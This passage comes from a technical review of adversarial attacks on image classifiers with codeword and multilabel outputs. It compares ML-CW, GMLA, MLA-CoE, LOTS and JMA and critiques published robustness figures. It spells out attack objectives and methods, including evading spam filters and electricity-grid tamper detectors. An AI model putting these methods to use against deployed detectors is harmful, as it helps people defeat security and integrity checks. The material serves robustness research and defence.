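The 99.8% drop in targeted success and the paper's best result against untargeted attacks both come from the original attack on MNIST, which treats the 128 outputs as class scores. An older attack, L-BFGS with squared error as its loss, reached 77.6% success on the same network.

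The adapted attack has no limit on distortion, so its remaining failures come from the search, which ran for only five steps of 1,000 iterations each. The loss as printed also measures distances from the logits, while the network compares codewords with the outputs after tanh, so the best-matching class can differ between the two. On CIFAR-10, PGD reached every target at a distortion limit of 0.35, compared with 0.03 for the one-hot network. This difference may reflect some real robustness, but another attack might succeed at a limit much lower than 0.35.

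### ECNN and its doubtful numbers

The error-correcting neural network (ECNN) of Song and colleagues trains 30 binary classifiers together. The classifiers share most of their layers, and a term in the training loss keeps their outputs diverse. The codewords must be far apart, and no two bits may divide the classes in nearly the same way. To test the second requirement, Song and colleagues built a code in which half the bits were the inverse of the other half. The codewords were still far apart, but accuracy under PGD fell from 71.6% to 31.1%. A bit and its inverse divide the classes identically, so they tend to fail together, and the second adds little error correction.

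Following Tramèr and colleagues, Song and colleagues adapted their main attack by leaving out the unstable logarithm and using the margin loss on the class scores. On CIFAR-10, ECNN's accuracy was 85.1% on unaltered images, 71.6% under PGD at $\epsilon = 0.04$, and 80.8% under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

Their other results give reasons to doubt these figures. In another experiment with the same ECNN configuration, PGD reduced accuracy to 59.6% at $\epsilon = 0.03$. Worst-case accuracy at 0.04 can't be higher, so the attack behind the 71.6% missed many adversarial examples. On MNIST, accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack was 99.4%, the same as on unaltered images. Unless they capped the distortion, the attack failed completely. Their PGD attack also left Verma and Swami's 16-bit ensemble with 63.1% accuracy, although Verma and Swami had measured 51.5% at the smaller limit of 0.031.

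In an appendix, Song and colleagues tried two attacks on the individual bits, using a slightly different version of ECNN. The network's accuracy was 81.5% under the bit-level attack and 79.1% under PGD on the logits. They suggest that training with a similar margin loss may have counteracted both attacks, but they also suspect that the attacks' settings or loss functions were "not optimized".

### Multi-way encoding with adversarial training

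Kim and colleagues gave each class a random vector of 2,000 numbers, orthogonal to the others, and assigned each image to the class whose vector was nearest the network's output. They wanted attacks to transfer less well between networks. In one-hot networks, the correct class fixes the signs of the cross-entropy gradient at the last layer, so separately trained networks have similar gradients. On MNIST, the correlation between the input gradients of two networks was 0.35 with one-hot outputs and 0.08 with the new encoding.

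For the white-box tests, they adapted the margin loss to squared distances. This suits the network well. If $f$ is the output and all class vectors $e_i$ have the same length, the difference between two squared distances is

$$\|f-e_i\|^2 - \|f-e_y\|^2 = 2f\cdot(e_y-e_i)$$

The loss is therefore linear in the outputs and can't saturate at the last layer.

A network that combined the encoding with adversarial training kept 52.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 5,000 steps, 50 restarts and a limit of 8/255 (about 0.031), compared with 44.9% for an adversarially trained one-hot network. The first network was also more accurate on unaltered images, at 89.4% against 87.3%.

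These numbers are more believable than ECNN's. Accuracy was 56.9% under an attack without gradients and at least 65.2% on transferred examples, so the white-box attack was the strongest, as it should be. When Kim and colleagues removed the limit on distortion, the attack succeeded on every image. It would still be worth running a direct attack on each wrong class vector, like the one that broke the class-centre network. The encoding adds 7.5 percentage points, and most of the robustness comes from adversarial training.

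### A separate network for every bit

Philippon and Gagné suspected that earlier ensembles failed because their bits shared layers. They trained ensembles that shared layers to different degrees, without adversarial training. The table gives each ensemble's CIFAR-10 accuracy under the strongest $L_\infty$ attack on it, with perturbations limited to 0.031.

| Code length | Layers shared by four bits | Shared by two bits | All bits separate |
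|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.4% | 7.1% | 26.4% |
| 32 bits | 3.3% | 11.7% | 25.0% |

Separate networks matter far more than longer codes, but they are not enough on their own, since an ensemble of 16 separate one-hot networks fell to 0.0%. Withstanding attack seems to require both separate networks and a different task for each.

Song and colleagues had found, by contrast, that sharing layers helped. ECNN's accuracy under PGD fell from 71.6% to 51.1% when its classifiers shared no layers, which they attributed to overfitting. Philippon and Gagné's result is more reliable, given the problems with Song and colleagues' attack.

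The adapted attacks on the separate networks included the margin loss on class scores, versions without tanh, and versions that kept successful images from earlier steps. Keeping earlier successes made the largest difference, lowering accuracy on the 16-bit ensemble from 41.1% to 26.4%. PGD moved by a third of the perturbation limit at every step, so it could easily leave a region where it had already succeeded.

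The 26.4% is still an upper bound on accuracy under attack. It comes from the best single attack, and counting an image as broken when any of the attacks succeeds could lower it but not raise it. The attacks were also untargeted. Running one towards each of the nine wrong classes might lower the figure further, as it helped reduce the accuracy of Verma and Swami's ensemble from below 20% to below 5%. Even 26.4% is well below the 44.9% that Kim and colleagues measured for an adversarially trained one-hot network at nearly the same perturbation limit.

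Philippon and Gagné therefore also combined their ensembles with adversarial training. An attack on the whole ensemble only has to change a few of its bits, so the networks for the other bits learn little from training on the attacked images. Philippon and Gagné instead created separate adversarial examples for each bit's network, and report that this improved robustness further.

Verma and Swami took their output codes from a Hadamard matrix, and Philippon and Gagné generated theirs at random. The more recent *Contrastive ECOC* (2025) learns its codes for adversarial defence. *HiER-BLS* deals with errors in the weights instead of altered images, and robustness there depends on how far those errors move the outputs relative to the boundaries between classes.

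## How is the attack rebuilt for multilabel classifiers?

In a multilabel classifier, no label has to score higher than another, so a margin between labels has no meaning. An attack has to push each label's score across its own threshold instead. Researchers therefore replaced the single margin in the Carlini-Wagner attack with a sum of terms, one per label. The modified attack works well when few labels have to change, but is less reliable when many do.

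### Labels to flip and labels to keep

*Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations*, by Qingquan Song and three colleagues, defines the attacker's task. A targeted attack succeeds if it flips every label in a chosen set $A$ and none in a second set $B$. The remaining labels may change or stay the same. An untargeted attack succeeds if it makes any label wrong.

Suppose a spammer wants to spread advertisements that look like landscape photographs. A recommendation system labels each picture by subject and checks for spam. The spammer needs to remove the label "spam" but keep "scenery", so that the system recommends the picture to people who like landscapes. Here $A$ contains "spam" and $B$ contains "scenery". The same technique can protect privacy, for example by altering a photograph so that a classifier misidentifies its sensitive attributes but still recognises everything else.

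### From one margin to a sum of hinges

Let $t_i$ be +1 if the attacker wants label $i$ to be present and −1 if not, and let $p_i$ be the label's sigmoid output. The label is on the wrong side of its threshold when $t_i(0.5-p_i)$ is positive. The multilabel version of the attack, ML-CW, cuts this number off at zero, adds up the results, and weighs the sum against the size of the change:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2 + c\sum_{i\in A\cup B}\max\bigl(t_i(0.5-p_i),\ 0\bigr)$$

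Each term is a hinge, which is positive while the label is wrong and zero once it is right. The example logits $(2.0,\ -1.0,\ 0.5,\ 0.2)$ give probabilities of 0.88, 0.27, 0.62 and 0.55. If the attacker wants only labels 2 and 3 to apply, the hinges are 0.38, 0.23, 0 and 0.05, and they sum to 0.66. Label 3, the label in $B$, adds to the sum only if the attack accidentally removes it.

ML-CW keeps the original attack's change of variables, cut-off at zero and search for $c$, but it uses sigmoid outputs instead of logits. Confident labels therefore saturate, because the slope of the sigmoid is 0.1 at a logit of 2 but only 0.0025 at a logit of 6. With logits, the hinge would be $\max(-t_iz_i,\ 0)$, and the example would give $2.0+1.0+0.2=3.2$. This is half the lead of 6.4 calculated earlier by treating every label vector as a codeword. The logit version of ML-CW is therefore half the multilabel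 Carlini-Wagner margin.

*LESSON* (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used the logit version against a detector that labels each meter in an electricity grid as normal or tampered with. The attacker wants the falsified meters to look normal, ideally without making any other meter look suspicious. The attack limits the change with a tanh and stops at the first success, so it needs no $c$. On a standard test grid with 118 nodes, it succeeded on every sample when the falsification was small. When the falsification was large, the success rate fell to 81% in the easiest version of the task and 42% in the hardest, where every meter had to look normal and the attacker's intended error had to stay intact.

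### One constant for many labels

A single $c$ now multiplies every label's hinge, and a change that lowers one hinge can raise another. Suppose a picture shows a bicycle and a person, with logits of 2 and 1, and the attacker wants to remove only the bicycle. Suppose also that the fastest way to lower the bicycle's logit reduces it by 4 per unit of distance and the person's by 5. The person's logit reaches zero after a distance of 0.2, when the bicycle's is still 1.2. Beyond that point, the bicycle's hinge falls by $4c$ per unit while the person's rises by $5c$, so descent stops making progress in this direction. Raising $c$ doesn't help, because it multiplies both terms. If the two rates were swapped, the attack would remove both labels.

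A real image can be changed in many other directions, and one of them may affect only the bicycle label, but the attack has to find it. Separate weights for each label could also help, though searching for them would take a lot of computation.

ML-CW starts its search at $c = 100{,}000$, then multiplies $c$ by ten after each failure and halves it after each success. The search runs for ten rounds of up to 1,000 iterations each, so even if every round succeeds, $c$ never falls below about 195. The original search starts from a very small $c$ to keep the change small, so ML-CW may alter images more than necessary.

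The search also needs a new rule for choosing its result, since it may never find an image that gets every label right. ML-CW returns the image that gets the most labels in $A$ and $B$ right, and uses the size of the change only to break ties. An image with 19 of 20 labels right is therefore a usable result.

### What counts as success?

If each of 20 labels were correct 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 would be correct about 82% of the time ($0.99^{20}$). Real errors are not independent. With the same 1% error rate per label, the share of images with all 20 labels correct could range from 80%, if no image had more than one error, to 99%, if all errors fell on the same images.

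A per-label score can also be high when the attack fails completely. If the attacker wants to flip two labels out of 20, an unaltered image already scores 90% because the other 18 labels are right. *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* avoids this problem by reporting errors in $A$ and $B$ separately. Other papers measure only whether every label in $A$ changed, or whether the classifier shows at least a certain number of labels, so their success rates are not comparable.

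### ML-CW on photographs

Qingquan Song's group attacked Inception v3 networks that they had retrained on two collections of photographs, VOC 2007 and VOC 2012, each with 20 labels. They replaced the softmax with sigmoids and trained the networks to rank present labels above absent ones. The networks got about 5% of the individual labels wrong on unaltered test images, so the group attacked only images for which every predicted label was correct.

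In one test, they flipped one present and one absent label per image and tried to keep the other 18 unchanged. In another, they flipped all 20. The table shows the VOC 2007 results for 1,000 images per test. Distortion is the root mean square change per pixel value, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

| Attack | Two labels: distortion | Not flipped | Other labels lost | All 20: distortion | Not flipped |
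|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 5.9 | 90.5% | 0.6% | 9.8 | 94.3% |
| ML-DP | 11.1 | 71.5% | 0.8% | 19.2 | 91.6% |
| ML-CW | 2.4 | 5.0% | 0.4% | 9.2 | 55.1% |
| Rank I | 3.2 | 19.0% | 4.2% | 3.9 | 84.5% |
| Rank II | 5.2 | 0% | 0.6% | 6.3 | 87.6% |

When only two labels had to change, ML-CW altered the images least and rarely failed. Its error rates amount to an average of 0.17 wrong labels per image, so at least 83% of the images must have had all 20 labels right. On VOC 2012, the same calculation gives at least 95%.

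When all 20 labels had to change, ML-CW left more than half of them unflipped on VOC 2007 but only 5.2% on VOC 2012. This gap is hard to explain, because the two datasets have the same labels and the networks were about equally accurate. The 5.2% rate still means an average of about one unflipped label per image, and the share of images with every label flipped could be anywhere from almost none to about 95%.

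The changed labels also tended to end up close to the threshold, because the hinge loss falls to zero as soon as a label matches the attacker's target. When the attack removed "person" or added "sheep", the average probability of that label afterwards was near 0.5. ML-CW has no equivalent of the confidence $\kappa$, although it would be easy to add one for each label. Saving the attacked images as JPEG files moved many predictions back towards their original values. The same happened with Rank II, which had pushed the labels further, so the small margin isn't the only reason the predictions moved back.

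### Attacks on the order of the labels

Rank I and Rank II, from the same paper, are meant for systems that rank labels instead of applying a threshold. The goal of Rank I is to score every label that should be present above every label that should be absent, with the labels that don't matter in between. The original image may already meet this goal. Suppose three labels score 0.01, 0.98 and 0.99, and the attacker wants to remove the second and keep the third. The third already ranks highest, so the loss is zero on the original image. When the goal was to remove "person" from 100 images, Rank I failed on 98 and hardly altered the pictures.

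Rank II fixes this by also requiring a removed label to fall below the labels that were already absent, and an added label to rise above those that were already present. It removed "person" from all 100 images without disturbing any other label, while ML-CW failed on 7. But it needed a distortion of 5.2, compared with 1.6 for ML-CW. It did worse at adding "sheep", failing on 15 images, compared with 8 for ML-CW. Most pictures have only one or two labels, so a label can rank first and still have a probability below 0.5.

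The ranking attacks are therefore the better choice if the attacker cares about the order of the labels, or wants a wide margin and can accept a larger change. In the test with all 20 labels, they ordered the labels better than ML-CW did and with less distortion, but most labels stayed on the wrong side of 0.5.

*TkML-AP* (2021) deals with systems that return the $k$ highest-scoring labels. Comparing scores makes sense again for these systems, but an attack may have to move several labels into or out of the list.

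### Linear approximations

ML-DP, the multilabel version of DeepFool, treats each label's output as a linear function of the pixels. At each step it solves for the smallest change that brings every label in $A$ and $B$ to its threshold, then repeats with new gradients. ML-DP made the largest changes in the table above but left most labels unflipped.

Qingquan Song's group attributed ML-DP's poor results to the difficulty of meeting many linear constraints at once, but the printed algorithm suggests a more specific cause. The constraints are inequalities, since a label that should stay present may have any probability above 0.5. ML-DP solves them as equations, so it can push such a label's probability from 0.99 down toward exactly 0.5. This makes the change to the input larger and leaves the label where a small error can flip it.

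MLA-LP, which Zhou, Luo and colleagues introduced in *Generating Multi-label Adversarial Examples by Linear Programming* (2020), keeps the inequalities but uses them to limit each label's loss instead of its output. It approximates these limits as linear and finds the smallest $L_\infty$ change that meets them all. Linear programming can solve this linearized problem exactly. They reported competitive success and much smaller distortions than earlier multilabel attacks.

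Later tests confirmed that MLA-LP disturbs few other labels, but it often failed to flip its target labels. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024), in *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*, explain that the linear program may have no solution when labels are closely related. An image has far more pixels than labels, so this should happen only if some labels' gradients nearly coincide or if limits on the pixels rule out a solution. When a solution existed, the attack worked well, so MLA-LP's low distortion partly reflects which images it succeeded on.

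Tondi and colleagues point out that ML-DP and MLA-LP cannot attack a codeword network because they need a threshold for each output. The next section compares ML-CW with JMA, their own attack, which works on codeword networks.

### When the labels contradict each other

An attack can flip exactly the labels it targets and still be detectable, because the resulting labels may be inconsistent. For example, if it removes "bicycle" but leaves "vehicle" and "wheeled vehicle", the classifier reports a vehicle of no particular kind. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2022), in *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency*, used such inconsistencies to detect attacks. They expanded VOC's 20 labels to 35 by arranging them in a tree taken from WordNet, a dictionary database. Their check raises an alarm if the classifier reports a general label without any of the specific labels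 below it.

The experiments used PGD with a cross-entropy loss to remove one label per image from the output of ML-GCN, a classifier that explicitly learns how labels relate to each other. An attack that ignored all other labels succeeded on every VOC image, but the check caught 72% of these successes. Adding a term to keep all other labels fixed raised this to 95%, because the attack then kept labels such as "vehicle" after removing "bicycle". The final version added related labels to $A$, the set to flip, before the attack started, and kept the remaining labels, $B$, fixed. It succeeded on every image and the check caught none. The optimiser was the same in all three cases, so the difference came from the choice of $A$ and $B$.

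In their 2024 paper, Mahmood and Elhamifar also measured how the gradients for flipping and keeping labels interact. On OpenImages, a collection with 9,600 labels, the two gradients often pointed in nearly opposite directions. Their remedy is to remove the part of the flipping gradient $g_A$ that lies along the keeping gradient $g_B$:

$$g = g_A - \frac{g_A\cdot g_B}{\|g_B\|_2^2}\,g_B$$

A small step along $g$ leaves the keeping loss unchanged. The full attack, GMLA, uses this projection and also adds related labels to $A$. The table shows results against ML-GCN with one target label and an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.01. NUS-WIDE is a collection of web photographs. "Consistent" means that the target label flipped and the output passed the check.

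| Attack | VOC: flipped | VOC: consistent | VOC: unrelated labels changed | NUS-WIDE: flipped | NUS-WIDE: consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip only | 100% | 75.5% | 4.9% | 99.7% | 43.5% |
| Flip and keep | 99.9% | 68.9% | 3.0% | 96.4% | 27.4% |
| MLA-LP | 56.1% | 6.7% | 0.1% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| GMLA | 100% | 99.4% | 2.7% | 99.2% | 95.8% |

The consistency rates depend heavily on the setup. The flip-and-keep attack passes the check on 69% of VOC images here. The 2022 paper reported 5% for an attack with the same objective but a smaller limit and a different choice of targets. GMLA has a large advantage in both papers.

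These results don't show that ML-CW has the same weakness. The flip-and-keep attack uses cross-entropy, which pushes the kept labels towards greater confidence even when they are unlikely to flip. In ML-CW, the hinge for each kept label is zero until that label crosses its threshold, so the conflict begins only then.

When a classifier has thousands of labels, keeping every non-target label unchanged may be unrealistic. On OpenImages, GMLA with one target changed 0.32% of the unrelated labels, or about 30 per image.

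### Making many labels appear

*Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compares nine attacks on the task of making a classifier report as many labels as possible. An attack succeeded if the classifier reported at least a set number of labels, no matter which ones. This is easier than producing a chosen label vector, because the attack never has to remove a label and can add the easiest ones first.

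The attacks targeted ML-GCN and ML-LIW, a rebuilt version of the retrained Inception network. The table shows success rates for three of the attacks. Momentum gradient sign adds momentum to iterative gradient sign.

| Network and dataset | Labels required | ML-CW | Momentum gradient sign | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-GCN, VOC 2007 | all 20 | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| ML-GCN, NUS-WIDE | all 81 | 99.2% | 83.2% | 0% |
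| ML-LIW, VOC 2007 | 17 of 20 | 66.2% | 15.9% | 0% |
| ML-LIW, VOC 2012 | all 20 | 42.2% | 97.3% | 53.3% |
| ML-LIW, NUS-WIDE | 65 of 81 | 100% | 24.5% | 2.0% |

ML-CW and momentum gradient sign were the strongest overall, but ML-CW had big advantages in the comparison. It could run for 10,000 iterations with no limit on distortion, while the gradient sign attacks had 40 iterations. PGD's step size was 0.002, so its steps could move a pixel by at most 0.08 in total, compared with 0.4 for momentum gradient sign. The published tables don't list distortions, so some of ML-CW's success may have come from making larger changes. The clearest exception to that success is VOC 2012, where both of the other attacks beat ML-CW despite their limits.

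No attack could make ML-LIW output all the labels for NUS-WIDE or for COCO, which has 80 labels. ML-CW's success rate fell from 100% at 65 labels to 0% at the full number. Because all nine attacks failed at the same point, the cause is more likely in the network than in any particular loss.

The single-step and linear attacks mostly failed at far fewer labels. On ML-GCN with VOC 2007, fast gradient sign made two labels appear on only 0.9% of images. ML-DP did so on 47% and MLA-LP on 67%, but both fell below 1% when five labels were required. On ML-LIW with COCO, however, ML-DP made nine labels appear on 98% of images.

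### When the attacker sees only the labels

All the attacks so far need gradients. Chen, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *MLA-CoE*, attack a classifier that returns only its list of labels, with no probabilities. The goal is to hide one label and keep all the others. A hinge loss is no use here, because the attacker can't see how close a label is to its threshold. MLA-CoE instead starts from a heavily altered image that already works and reduces the alteration:

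1. An object detector, trained on separate data, finds the object to hide. The attack blurs that region and checks that only the intended label disappears. If this fails, it tries other ways of building a starting image.
2. A binary search moves the altered image as close to the original as possible.
3. The attack divides the changed values into 1,000 groups. In each group it restores about three quarters of the values, chosen at random, and keeps the restoration if the classifier's labels stay as intended.
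4. An evolutionary algorithm shrinks the remaining changes, one group at a time, and tests each candidate on the complete image.

Chen and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries per image and counted only changes with an $L_2$ length below 38.8, the length of a change of 0.05 to every value. The table gives success rates for 100 images per row, alongside those of the two earlier label-only attacks.

| Network and dataset | MLA-CoE | ML-LBA | ML-BA |
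|---|---|---|---|
| ML-GCN, VOC 2007 | 81% | 41% | 22% |
| ML-GCN, VOC 2012 | 91% | 51% | 35% |
| ML-LIW, VOC 2007 | 66% | 33% | 14% |
| ML-LIW, VOC 2012 | 73% | 30% | 21% |

MLA-CoE at least nearly doubled the success rate of the better earlier attack in every test, a difference too large to be due to the small samples. Its changes to each image are concentrated in a few places. On ML-GCN with VOC 2007, their average length was 15.5, well below the limit, but the most altered value in each image changed by 0.52 on average. The gradient attacks that Mahmood and Elhamifar ran on the same kind of network removed a label from nearly every VOC image without changing any value by more than 0.01, although an attack could count as successful even if other labels changed.

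## Can one attack handle every output encoding?

Two attacks, LOTS and JMA, work with any output encoding. LOTS alters an image until the network's internal activations resemble those for a chosen target. JMA calculates the smallest change to the image that should produce logits that the network decodes as the target. In its developers' tests, JMA reached more targets than attacks built for codeword or multilabel networks, and took far less time. On a one-hot network, however, it altered the images more than the Carlini-Wagner attack did.

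### LOTS: imitating the target

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, designed LOTS (layerwise origin-target synthesis) for face recognition. Many such systems drop the network's last layer and compare the numbers from the layer before it, the face descriptor, with stored descriptors of known people. There is no class score to raise, so LOTS reduces the distance to a target list of numbers $t$:

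$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|t - f(x')\|_2^2$$

Here $f$ can be the output of any layer. At each step, LOTS scales the gradient so that the largest change to any pixel value is one brightness step out of 255. It stops as soon as the system accepts the rounded image as the target.

Rozsa and colleagues tried to make each of 12 faces impersonate about 2,620 people. Within 500 steps, LOTS always succeeded against systems that compare descriptors, and slightly over 98% of the time against the complete classification network. Each face failed to impersonate 41 to 45 people on that network, mostly the same ones. Longer runs produced clearly visible changes. *FAME* (2026) still uses LOTS to attack face recognition.

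LOTS can also work on the logits, moving all of them at once whatever they encode. To get target logits, Tondi and colleagues averaged the logits of up to 50 images of the wanted class for codeword networks, and up to 20 images with the wanted labels for multilabel networks. This requires suitable images, and many label combinations never occur in a dataset. Rozsa and colleagues allow any target, so an attacker could also invent logits with the right signs, but would have to guess realistic sizes.

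Averaging causes problems even when there are enough images. A crowded street and a football match may both have only the label "person", but the average of their logits may not resemble the logits of any real picture. On VOC2012, with label vectors taken from the training set, LOTS reached 66% of its targets, while JMA and ML-CW reached all of them.

The loss also doesn't measure how much the image changes. Reaching a fixed target may require a large change, even if other logits that decode to the same answer would require a smaller one.

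### The shortest change for a given shift

Tondi and colleagues published JMA, the Jacobian-induced Mahalanobis distance attack, in January 2024 and revised it in August 2025. It goes back to the original problem of finding the shortest change that produces the target answer, and solves it for a linear approximation of the network. With $J$ for the Jacobian of the logits at the image $x$:

$$z(x+\delta) \approx z(x) + J\delta$$

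Suppose the attacker wants to shift the logits by $d$. An image has far more pixel values than the network has outputs, so many different changes produce the same shift. The shortest one, and its squared length, are

$$\delta = J^T(JJ^T)^{-1}d, \qquad \|\delta\|_2^2 = d^T(JJ^T)^{-1}d$$

The entries of $JJ^T$ are the inner products between the gradients of the outputs, so the formula accounts for how a change aimed at one output affects the others. The square root of $d^T(JJ^T)^{-1}d$ is a Mahalanobis distance, which here gives more weight to directions in which the image has to change more to move the logits.

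The inverse exists only if $J$ has full rank, meaning that no output's gradient is a linear combination of the others. The printed proof also includes the claim that $J^TJ$ is positive definite, which is impossible with fewer outputs than pixel values, but the formula is correct.

### Choosing the shift

JMA then looks for the $d$ that requires the shortest change among all those that produce the target answer. For a one-hot or codeword network, the target's codeword has to match the shifted logits at least as well as any other codeword does:

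$$(z+d)\cdot C_t \ \ge\ (z+d)\cdot C_i \quad\text{for every class } i$$

With one-hot codewords, this only requires the target's logit to be at least as large as every other logit. With real codewords, the target can score highest even if some bits are wrong, but the bit-level attack still tries to correct them all.

A multilabel classifier with 20 labels has about a million possible label vectors, and so about a million conditions of this kind. But they all hold if each logit has the right sign, which takes only 20 conditions. With $t_i$ as +1 for a wanted label and −1 for an unwanted one:

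$$t_i\,(z_i + d_i) \ \ge\ 0 \quad\text{for every label } i$$

These are inequalities, so a label may move further than necessary. In a small example, an attacker wants to add two labels whose logits are −1 and −0.2. The logits must rise by at least 1 and 0.2. Suppose that both gradients have length 1 and that their inner product is 0.8, so that raising one label also raises the other. Then

$$JJ^T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \|\delta\|_2^2 = \frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 1.6\,d_1d_2}{0.36}$$

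The smallest sufficient shift is $(1,\ 0.2)$, but it requires an image change of length 1.41, because the attack has to limit the increase in the second label while raising the first. Moving along the first label's gradient alone gives a shift of $(1,\ 0.8)$ with a change of length 1.00. This overshoots the second threshold, but the image change is almost 30% shorter.

The inner product matters even more when the labels conflict. If both logits start at −1, the attack needs a change of length 1.05 at an inner product of 0.8, but 3.16 at −0.8. At −0.99 the length is 14.1, and at −1 no change can raise both labels. Even the best possible attack therefore has to change the image a lot when the gradients are strongly opposed. Mahmood and Elhamifar found such gradients in real multilabel networks when they tried to flip some labels and keep the rest.

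### A separate weight for every condition

All the conditions are linear in $d$, so JMA can write them together as $Ad \le b$. Tondi and colleagues then convert the problem to its dual, an equivalent problem with one unknown multiplier $\lambda_i$ for each condition:

$$\lambda^* = \arg\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^T A\,JJ^T A^T\lambda + b^T\lambda, \qquad \delta^* = -J^TA^T\lambda^*$$

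This is a non-negative least-squares problem, for which fast solvers exist. Tondi and colleagues chose a solver that adjusts one multiplier at a time and sets it to zero if it would become negative.

In the example with required shifts of 1 and 0.2, the solver starts with both multipliers at zero. It sets the first to 1, which raises the first logit by 1 and the second by 0.8. The second logit has now risen 0.6 more than required, so its best multiplier would be −0.6, and the solver sets it to zero. The result, $\lambda = (1, 0)$, gives the change along the first gradient found above.

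ML-CW, by contrast, multiplies every label's loss by the same constant $c$. This caused a problem in the earlier example, where the goal was to remove a bicycle while keeping a person. The bicycle's logit was 2 and the person's was 1, and the fastest way to lower the bicycle's logit by 4 lowered the person's by 5. Suppose the gradient of the person's logit has length 6. JMA would subtract 0.295 times the bicycle's gradient from the image and add 0.136 times the person's. This change has length 0.67 and lowers the bicycle's logit by 2 and the person's by exactly 1, so both end at the threshold. A change that ignored the person would have length 0.5 but would remove both labels.

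### Repeating the calculation

If the network were linear, one calculation would be enough. On a real network, JMA may have to repeat it:

1. Compute the logits and the Jacobian for the current image.
2. Solve for the multipliers, add $\delta^*$ to the image and clip the pixels to the range from 0 to 1.
3. If the network gives the target answer, search along the last step for a smaller change that still works, and stop.
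4. Otherwise, go back to the image from before step 2, move it by only a short distance $\epsilon$ in the direction of $\delta^*$, and start again.

The published iteration counts include the six steps of the final search. On CIFAR-10 codeword networks, JMA averaged 6.1 iterations with $\epsilon = 0.5$, so at least nine in ten images needed no repetition. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, it averaged 14.8. The printed algorithm always tries the full $\delta^*$ first, so $\epsilon$ should affect only the other images, at most a tenth of the total, which can hardly explain such a difference. According to a footnote, a small $\epsilon$ can prevent success in one step, so the program probably shortens the first attempt too.

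Running time is a better comparison than iteration count. Each JMA iteration needs a gradient for every output, while a Carlini-Wagner iteration needs only one combined gradient, so iteration counts understate JMA's computation. The published counts for the Carlini-Wagner attacks are also too low, because they cover only the last value of $c$.

JMA can fail in long runs because the Jacobian occasionally loses full rank. Some shifts are then impossible, as in the two-label example with an inner product of −1.

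JMA has another possible problem on codeword networks. Tondi and colleagues ran it on the logits in all their experiments, which brings back the mismatch described earlier for attacks that leave out tanh. The logits can satisfy all of JMA's conditions while the network still assigns the input to another class. The required shift would then be zero, so the attack would have no direction to move in. JMA's high success rates on these networks suggest that this seldom happens.

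### One-hot networks: faster, but with larger changes

For each test, Tondi and colleagues attacked 200 images, each with a randomly chosen target, and counted an attack as failed if it took more than an hour. The table shows results for a one-hot network on GTSRB traffic signs. The typical change is the root mean square change per pixel value on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, calculated from the published PSNR.

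| Attack | Success | Typical change | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, largest budget | 82% | 2.3 | 1,885 s |
| JMA, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | 45% | 1.8 | 9.8 s |
| JMA, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 81% | 3.3 | 7.4 s |
| JMA, $\epsilon = 0.6$ | 98% | 5.3 | 2.5 s |

JMA can succeed more often than the Carlini-Wagner attack and takes seconds instead of half an hour. But at about the same success rate, its changes to the images are over 40% larger on average. They are larger still at a 98% success rate, though some of that further increase may come from images that are harder to attack, since the averages cover only successful attacks.

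A likely cause of JMA's larger changes is that its linear approximation is inaccurate over long steps. The Carlini-Wagner attack keeps refining its solution for thousands of steps, while JMA only searches along its last step once it has succeeded. Tondi and colleagues instead attribute the larger changes to JMA's tendency to modify all the scores, while the Carlini-Wagner attack concentrates on the target's score. This explanation is not convincing, because JMA's calculation would give the shortest change for a one-hot network too if the network were linear.

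JMA also worked on a network with 2,000 classes from ImageNet. It succeeded on every image in very few iterations, with distortion similar to that on GTSRB. Each calculation took longer because there were more conditions. Tondi and colleagues ran no other attack on this network.

The one-hot comparison also leaves out newer attacks. DDN, for example, needed only 100 steps to match or nearly match the full Carlini-Wagner attack in its developers' tests. JMA's speed advantage over such an attack would be much smaller.

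### Codeword networks

Here the Carlini-Wagner attack compares class scores, and ML-CW treats each bit as a separate label. Each cell gives the success rate, the typical change, in brightness steps, and the time per image. For the Carlini-Wagner and bit-level attacks, the table shows results at the largest budget. For JMA, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 on GTSRB, 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on MNIST.

| Attack | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
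|---|---|---|---|
| JMA | 98%, 3.1, 9 s | 100%, 2.7, 3 s | 100%, 19, 46 s |
| Bit-level | 93%, 3.5, 2,313 s | 99%, 3.5, 2,173 s | 73%, 20, 2,755 s |
| Carlini-Wagner | 31%, 2.7, 1,454 s | 99%, 3.2, 340 s | 52%, 24, 841 s |
| ML-CW | 78%, 7.9, 2,973 s | 57%, 8.1, 1,409 s | 64%, 30, 1,680 s |
| LOTS | 40%, 2.8, 98 s | 100%, 4.1, 9 s | 78%, 17, 600 s |

On GTSRB, JMA is better than the other attacks. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ it has the same 93% success rate as the bit-level attack, but its changes are about 20% smaller and it takes 18 seconds instead of 39 minutes. The Carlini-Wagner attack's average change is small, but it is averaged over only the 31% of images on which the attack succeeded.

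On CIFAR-10, JMA is faster than the Carlini-Wagner attack, and its changes to the images are about 17% smaller. These distortions can be compared directly because both attacks succeed on nearly all images at full budget, with Carlini-Wagner reaching 99%. Tondi and colleagues write that the Carlini-Wagner attack has a much lower success rate and quote 49%, but that figure comes from its smallest budget, five search steps of up to 100 iterations.

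The text also reports a mean squared error of 0.0023 for JMA on MNIST at 100% success, but the lowest value in the table at that success rate is 0.0058. That is about the same as the bit-level attack's 0.0060, although JMA succeeds on many more images.

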